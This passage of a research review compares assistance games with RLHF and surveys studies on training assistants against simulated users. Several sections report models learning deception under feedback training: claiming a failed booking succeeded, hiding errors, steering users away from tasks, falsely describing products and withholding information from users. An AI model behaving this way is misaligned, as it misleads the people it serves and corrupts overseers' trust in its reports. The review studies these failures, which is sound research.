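Those results don't show that RLHF would work in MBAG. The person in the simulated house stated the request, so the agent didn't have to infer a hidden goal. The agent was also often competent after imitation training, before RLHF began. Raters supplied about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, which is far beyond the budget of a typical university laboratory. Using simulated raters would be cheaper but would test a narrower question.

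RLHF often uses PPO, but assistants trained with it built at most 7.2% of the house in MBAG, even with exact rewards. A PPO assistant trained on a learned approximation of those rewards would probably fail too, and its failure would be weak evidence about human feedback.

### The argument that RLHF rewards deception

If the raters in RLHF can't see everything, an assistant can raise its score by improving only what they see. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true state and the person's actual goal, so an assistant gets no reward for merely looking successful.

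Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a precise version of this argument. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the return that a rater would estimate from partial observations. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the rater overestimates episodes, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi).$$

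With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, standard RLHF favors the policy with the highest J_obs. If the truly optimal policy looks worse to the rater, the favored policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation than the optimal policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the screen with a long log that the user doesn't want.

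Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a visible failure is worth −4 to the user, a hidden failure −5, and no attempt 0. A user rating an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant tried nothing. The user therefore values the empty log at −1 and prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, although the hidden failure is worse.

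Experiments with language models support the concern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

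In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to an assistance game. A shopping chatbot can see the features of three products but doesn't know the user's preferences in advance. The user relies on the chatbot for information and then chooses a product or buys nothing. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the user's requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $800 scores 0.8.

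When simulated users rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while their true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the users saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating, both satisfaction and the true score rose. This complicates the case for assistance games, because feedback after the outcome is still human feedback, and having better-informed raters removed much of the problem.

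Some of the evidence on real raters is in dispute. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made people approve more wrong answers without making the answers much more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found major bugs in the experiments and, after correcting one experiment, found no evidence for the original claims. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 results are no longer good evidence of how strong that incentive is in practice.

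### Optimal assistants can still hide information

An assistance game can give the assistant a reason to reveal its failures. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe a software installation that succeeds half the time. The person chooses whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. The optimal assistant turns on logging, because the person then runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5 points.

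But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the right reward may restrict what the person sees. One of their examples uses a person who follows Boltzmann rationality and has to choose between two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so the person values that setting at the average, 4. With β at 1, the expected rewards are

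$$\text{summary: } 4 \times 0.982 = 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times 0.731) + \tfrac{1}{2}(7 \times 0.999) = 3.86.$$

The assistant shows the summary because the full manual makes this person more likely to choose badly when the difference is small.

In a more troubling example, a person chooses between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant falsely presents one as a graphics machine to learn which kind the person prefers, so that it can choose better for them later. This can be a best response to a person who simply picks the option that looks better. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant doesn't need such tricks if it and the person can communicate freely and understand each other.

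They call this "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though few real users would know it. The examples are relevant to AssistanceZero because it also looks for a best response to a fixed human model. An assistance game removes the reward for merely looking successful, but it doesn't guarantee honesty.

MBAG can't test any of this, since the person can see the whole grid and the assistant can't send messages. Laidlaw and colleagues have shown that their assistant is more helpful than two imitation-trained assistants, but only theory supports the claim that it would also be less deceptive than an RLHF assistant.

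### When the judge or the human model is wrong

Most real tasks have no exact reward like MBAG's, so something less reliable has to judge success. For language assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model, given a description of the hidden task, could judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled only the simulated user would then earn a low reward.

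The assistant could still learn to fool the judge. The equation above applies to the judge as well as to a human rater, with E⁺ and E⁻ now measuring the judge's errors. Knowing the true goal helps the judge avoid some errors, but it doesn't help when the judge can't see whether a booking went through.

Williams and colleagues used a language model as a judge to remove training conversations it considered harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge often missed. The experiment shows how training can lead to harmful behavior that a judge fails to detect, but it doesn't test the proposal directly, because the judge filtered conversations rather than supplying the reward.

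Programmed rewards also have gaps. Abramson and colleagues trained some agents on exact rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly with people, whose requests were far more varied. Human feedback at least covered the requests people made.

A wrong human model may lead the assistant to misread real people or withhold information they could have used well, even if the reward is exact and fooling the simulated person earns no reward. In the manual example, an assistant that underestimates people would keep showing them the summary even if they rarely make mistakes.

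Modeling the rater better can also improve RLHF. Lang and colleagues tested a version that accounts for what the rater can see and what they believe. In three of four small examples, it found the best policy where standard RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In some cases, though, no amount of feedback is enough. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, comparisons can't show how much the user minds the suppression.

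Lang et al. and Emmons et al. both note that RLHF can be seen as a special case of assistance in which the person's only actions are judgments. The practical differences are therefore what the reward depends on and whether the assistant practices whole tasks with someone who responds to it.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would train four assistants in MBAG with the same starting network, human model, number of steps and amount of search. Each row in the table differs from the row above in one way.

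| Reward during training | Blueprint as a training label | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | AssistanceZero |
| Exact | No | The value of the blueprint labels |
| Learned from raters who see the blueprint and the whole house | No | RLHF with well-informed raters |
| Learned from raters who see the blueprint but only the outside of the house | No | RLHF with poorly informed raters |

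Without blueprint labels to train a goal head, the other three assistants would need a head that predicts the reward directly from the history. Raters could mark progress and setbacks in whole episodes, as in the simulated house. To limit the cost, a program could generate most of the marks from the cells a rater could see, and real raters could check a sample.

Each assistant would then work with human models not used in training, and finally with new participants. Besides the usual measures of help, the researchers should compare the raters' scores with the true distance to the blueprint. They could also ask people to approve or reject each finished house after seeing only the outside, and count how often people approve a house with mistakes. Wen and colleagues used a similar measure, and the bugs in their training setup don't make it less suitable here.

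If the assistant trained with well-informed raters did about as well as the one trained with exact rewards and no labels, human feedback would be a workable substitute for a programmed reward in MBAG. AssistanceZero's lead over SFT would then be weak evidence of its merits relative to RLHF. If poorly informed raters produced an assistant that built attractive walls around unfinished rooms, and people approved more of its faulty houses, that would directly support the argument about deception.

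The study would need more than 16 people. If ratings vary as much as they did in the original study and each person tries every assistant, detecting a half-point difference would take roughly 50 participants.

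## Training language-model assistants against simulated users

Most people use AI assistants as chatbots or coding tools rather than as builders in Minecraft. At the end of the AssistanceZero paper, Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. They did not carry out the plan, but in 2026 two other groups trained language models in closely related ways.

### Messages as actions

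Each part of the game's definition has a counterpart in the proposal:

| Part of the game | Language-model version |
|---|---|
| State s | All the messages so far |
| Actions A^H and A^R | Messages, which the two players write in turn until the human ends the conversation |
| Goal θ | A written description of a task, or a set of tests that a piece of code should pass |
| Distribution p(s₁, θ) | A large collection of tasks that people might want done |
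| Human policy π_H | A language model with instructions to act as someone who has that task, possibly after fine-tuning on real chats |
| Reward R | A second language model's verdict on whether the task is complete, or the results of the tests |

The state here is the full conversation history, rather than a grid as in MBAG, and a language model takes it as input for each reply. The goal is still hidden from the assistant, so with a fixed simulated user the assistant's problem is again an assistance POMDP.

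The proposal doesn't name a learning algorithm. Both 2026 studies used reinforcement learning without tree search, an approach that had failed in MBAG. Early training is probably easier with a pretrained language model, because many of its first replies are already useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect this kind of training to encourage clarifying questions. As an invented example, suppose that a request has two equally likely meanings, a completed task earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.95 per exchange. If the reward covered only the next reply, a guess would be worth 0.5 and a question nothing. Over a whole conversation, asking first is worth 0.95. But guessing becomes more attractive too, because the user can correct a wrong guess. If the user always does so, guessing is worth

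$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.975,$$

slightly more than asking. If the user overlooks half of the wrong guesses and ends the conversation, guessing is worth only about 0.74. Whether the assistant learns to ask therefore depends on how often the simulated user overlooks mistakes.

Hidden tests have a similar effect in coding. A programmer might try a function on three inputs and be satisfied, but the reward depends on ten tests. This gives the assistant an incentive to look for bugs that its user would miss.

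### A close relative of the recipe

The nearest match comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Their aim was to compare simulated users, but the training has most of the parts of an assistance game. The goals come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model summarized what each person had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. Training then ran as follows:

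1. The simulated user receives the summary and writes a message.
2. The assistant, which sees only the conversation, replies.
3. The two continue until the simulated user ends the conversation or has sent five messages.
4. Two judge models read the summary and the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the replies from higher-scoring conversations more likely.

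The judges rate the quality of the replies against a rubric, so the reward is broader than the one Laidlaw and colleagues have in mind, which depends on whether the task was completed.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three of them were only prompted to play a user. The first generated the whole conversation, the second opened with a real person's first message, and the third was given a random personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, which is behavior cloning for text.

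Another copy of the assistant was trained on single replies, as is usual in RLHF. It read the beginning of a recorded conversation, wrote the next reply and received a score from the same judges. The conversations were real, but the assistant never had to continue one after its own reply.

| Training | Checklist items satisfied (%) | Wins against the original assistant (%) | Score with an unfamiliar simulated user (0–100) |
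|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1 | – | 61.1 |
| Plain prompted user | 53.6 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| Prompted user, real first message | 56.6 | 59.9 | 74.7 |
| Prompted user with personality | 57.7 | 61.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5 | 68.4 | 82.8 |
| Single replies, no simulated user | 61.0 | 67.9 | 80.9 |

The first two columns of results come from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the final reply. The last column uses a second simulated user, which was fine-tuned on different WildChat data and was not used to train the assistants.

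Training on full conversations was not an advantage in itself. On WildBench, the assistant trained on single replies beat all three trained with prompted users and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favors single-reply training because it also presents a recorded conversation and scores only the next reply, so an assistant gets no credit for asking a good question earlier. In full conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user led by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, but that test favors training on full conversations.

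This experiment only partly substitutes for the missing comparison with RLHF. Both assistants learned from language-model judges rather than human feedback, so it measures the value of practicing whole conversations.

### Letting the simulated user give the reward

Running judge models takes a lot of computation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users that can supply the reward themselves. Before each new message, the simulated user privately evaluates the assistant's last reply with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback. In one example, the simulated user rates a reply 2 because the assistant has misunderstood the setup, but sends only the message "try something different".

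Real users don't write down such evaluations, so the large language model Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 238,636 of them for recorded WildChat conversations. Naous and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on the messages and evaluations together. They compared the simulated ratings with those that human participants had given the assistant in 909 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the model's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order.) The improvement was not statistically significant for the largest model.

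They then trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, using simulated users with 4 billion, and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Checklist items satisfied (%) | Training computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 28.8 ± 0.2 | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8 ± 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Prompted | User's own rating | 40.5 ± 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned on messages | Judge | 40.6 ± 0.2 | 5.3 |
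| Fine-tuned on messages and evaluations | Judge | 41.1 ± 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned on messages and evaluations | User's own rating | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 2.5 |

Every version gained at least 11 points, and the best and worst are less than 2 points apart. The margins come from sampling each trained assistant repeatedly, not from training it repeatedly, so the ranking is uncertain, but the saving in computation is much clearer.

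Fine-tuning the simulated user on real messages also helped less here than in Suh and colleagues' earlier study. With a judge, it added 0.8 points, whereas the earlier study found a gap of 4.9 points between the fine-tuned user and the prompted user that opened with a real message. The size of the simulated users may explain part of the difference. When Suh and colleagues increased the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained against it satisfied 64.8% of checklist items, up from 60.7%. Making the prompted user larger had no significant effect.

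Using the simulated user's rating as the reward gives up an important feature of an assistance game, because the rating reflects the user's impression rather than whether the user's goal was met. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the private thoughts to things a user could notice. An assistant that convinced the simulated user that broken code worked would therefore get a high rating, even though hidden tests would expose the failure. The method is closer to RLHF with a simulated rater who also takes part in the conversation.

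### Goals that change during a conversation

All of these designs fix the goal before the first message. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, drop that assumption. In their version of the game, which they have since revised under a new title, the single goal θ becomes a set of goals G_t, each a sentence in ordinary language. Goals can enter, leave or change at every step, and the reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies:

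$$R(s_t, G_t) = \sum_{g \in G_t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ satisfies } g].$$

Solving such a game exactly is infeasible, so their assistant, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), approximates each step with existing language models and involves no reinforcement learning. A model compares candidate sets of goals in pairs, as described earlier. A clear win adds 2 to a candidate's win count W, and a clear loss adds 2 to its loss count L. GOOD estimates the candidate's win rate as

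$$\frac{W + 1}{W + L + 2}$$

and acts on candidates that reach 0.85, provided the estimate is precise enough. A candidate with only clear wins qualifies after three comparisons, but one that has lost once needs eight wins. GOOD also passes on the candidates that fell short, so the assistant can ask about them. The win rate is not the probability that a candidate is right, since several candidates can reach 0.85 at once.

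Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task, with a language model as the user and other models as judges. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. The researchers tried seven combinations of models and settings for GOOD but only one for each rival, which gave GOOD more chances to do well. People who rated a sample of the results mostly ranked the methods as the judge models did, but no real users talked to the assistants.

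Each simulated user also had a fixed written profile. One shopper, for example, was allergic to nuts from the start, even if the allergy came up only later. An ordinary assistance game covers this case, because the goal stays the same while the assistant learns more about it. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how GOOD handles a real change of mind.

Training an assistant on this reward would create a new risk if the user's goals could change. Suppose a shopper wants a dairy-free cake but the store has no dairy-free butter. The assistant could earn as much reward by talking the shopper out of the requirement as by finding a substitute, whereas it would earn nothing for such persuasion if the goal were fixed.

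### Learning from volunteers

In two public projects from Gensyn, assistants learned from volunteers instead of simulated users. One was BlockAssist, the Minecraft assistant mentioned earlier. *Introducing CodeAssist* presents the other, a similar system for short programming exercises, in which a fixed language model writes the code and a small trainable model decides when and how to help.

The exercises come with tests, but Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist* says that the training signal is the user's reaction. Code the user leaves alone earns a reward, and code the user deletes at once brings a harsh penalty. A bug the user doesn't notice therefore brings no penalty. The guide also warns that a user who deletes everything teaches the assistant to stop acting, which resembles the inaction of the PPO assistants in MBAG.

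Gensyn has discontinued both projects, as its *BlockAssist (Paused)* and *CodeAssist (Paused)* confirm. The company describes improvement after four or five CodeAssist sessions but reports no controlled test.

### Simulated users and real ones

Suh and colleagues tested three of their assistants with 283 people. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and exchanged at least five messages with two assistants side by side. At every turn, they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

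| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. original | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. trained with plain prompted user | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |
| Trained with plain prompted user vs. original | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |

Training raised the score of the assistant in the last row from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with its own simulated user, but people showed no clear preference for it over the original. Testing it only with that simulated user would have shown a large improvement that real users did not notice. Carroll and colleagues had found a similar problem with self-play in Overcooked.

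The study has some limits. Each assistant often had to continue from its rival's replies, so the ratings couldn't fully reflect the benefit of planning ahead. Participants judged individual replies, and nobody checked whether they ended up with better texts. The assistant trained on single replies was not included, so it remains unclear whether training on whole conversations helps real users. Naous and colleagues did not test any of their trained assistants with people.

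Prompted users seem to be poor partners because they are too cooperative. They write clear, well-organized messages and almost never end the conversation. The fine-tuned user usually ended the conversation when the real person had. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, a user who corrects every mistake would teach the assistant to guess.

The importance of a realistic simulated user may depend on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user satisfied more checklist items than the one trained with the plain prompted user, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In math and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. A simple simulated user might therefore be good enough for a coding assistant whose reward comes from hidden tests, though WildBench doesn't measure whether the assistant would ask the right questions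 first.

Fine-tuned simulated users can encounter situations that their training data doesn't cover. This one learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the new assistant's behavior changes during training. MBAG's cloned human models had the same problem when paired with a half-trained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few more messages, but the assistant might then not learn to ask questions that help only much later. Another option is to release the assistant periodically, record how people respond and retrain the simulated user, but this would require some of the human data collection that simulation is supposed to avoid.
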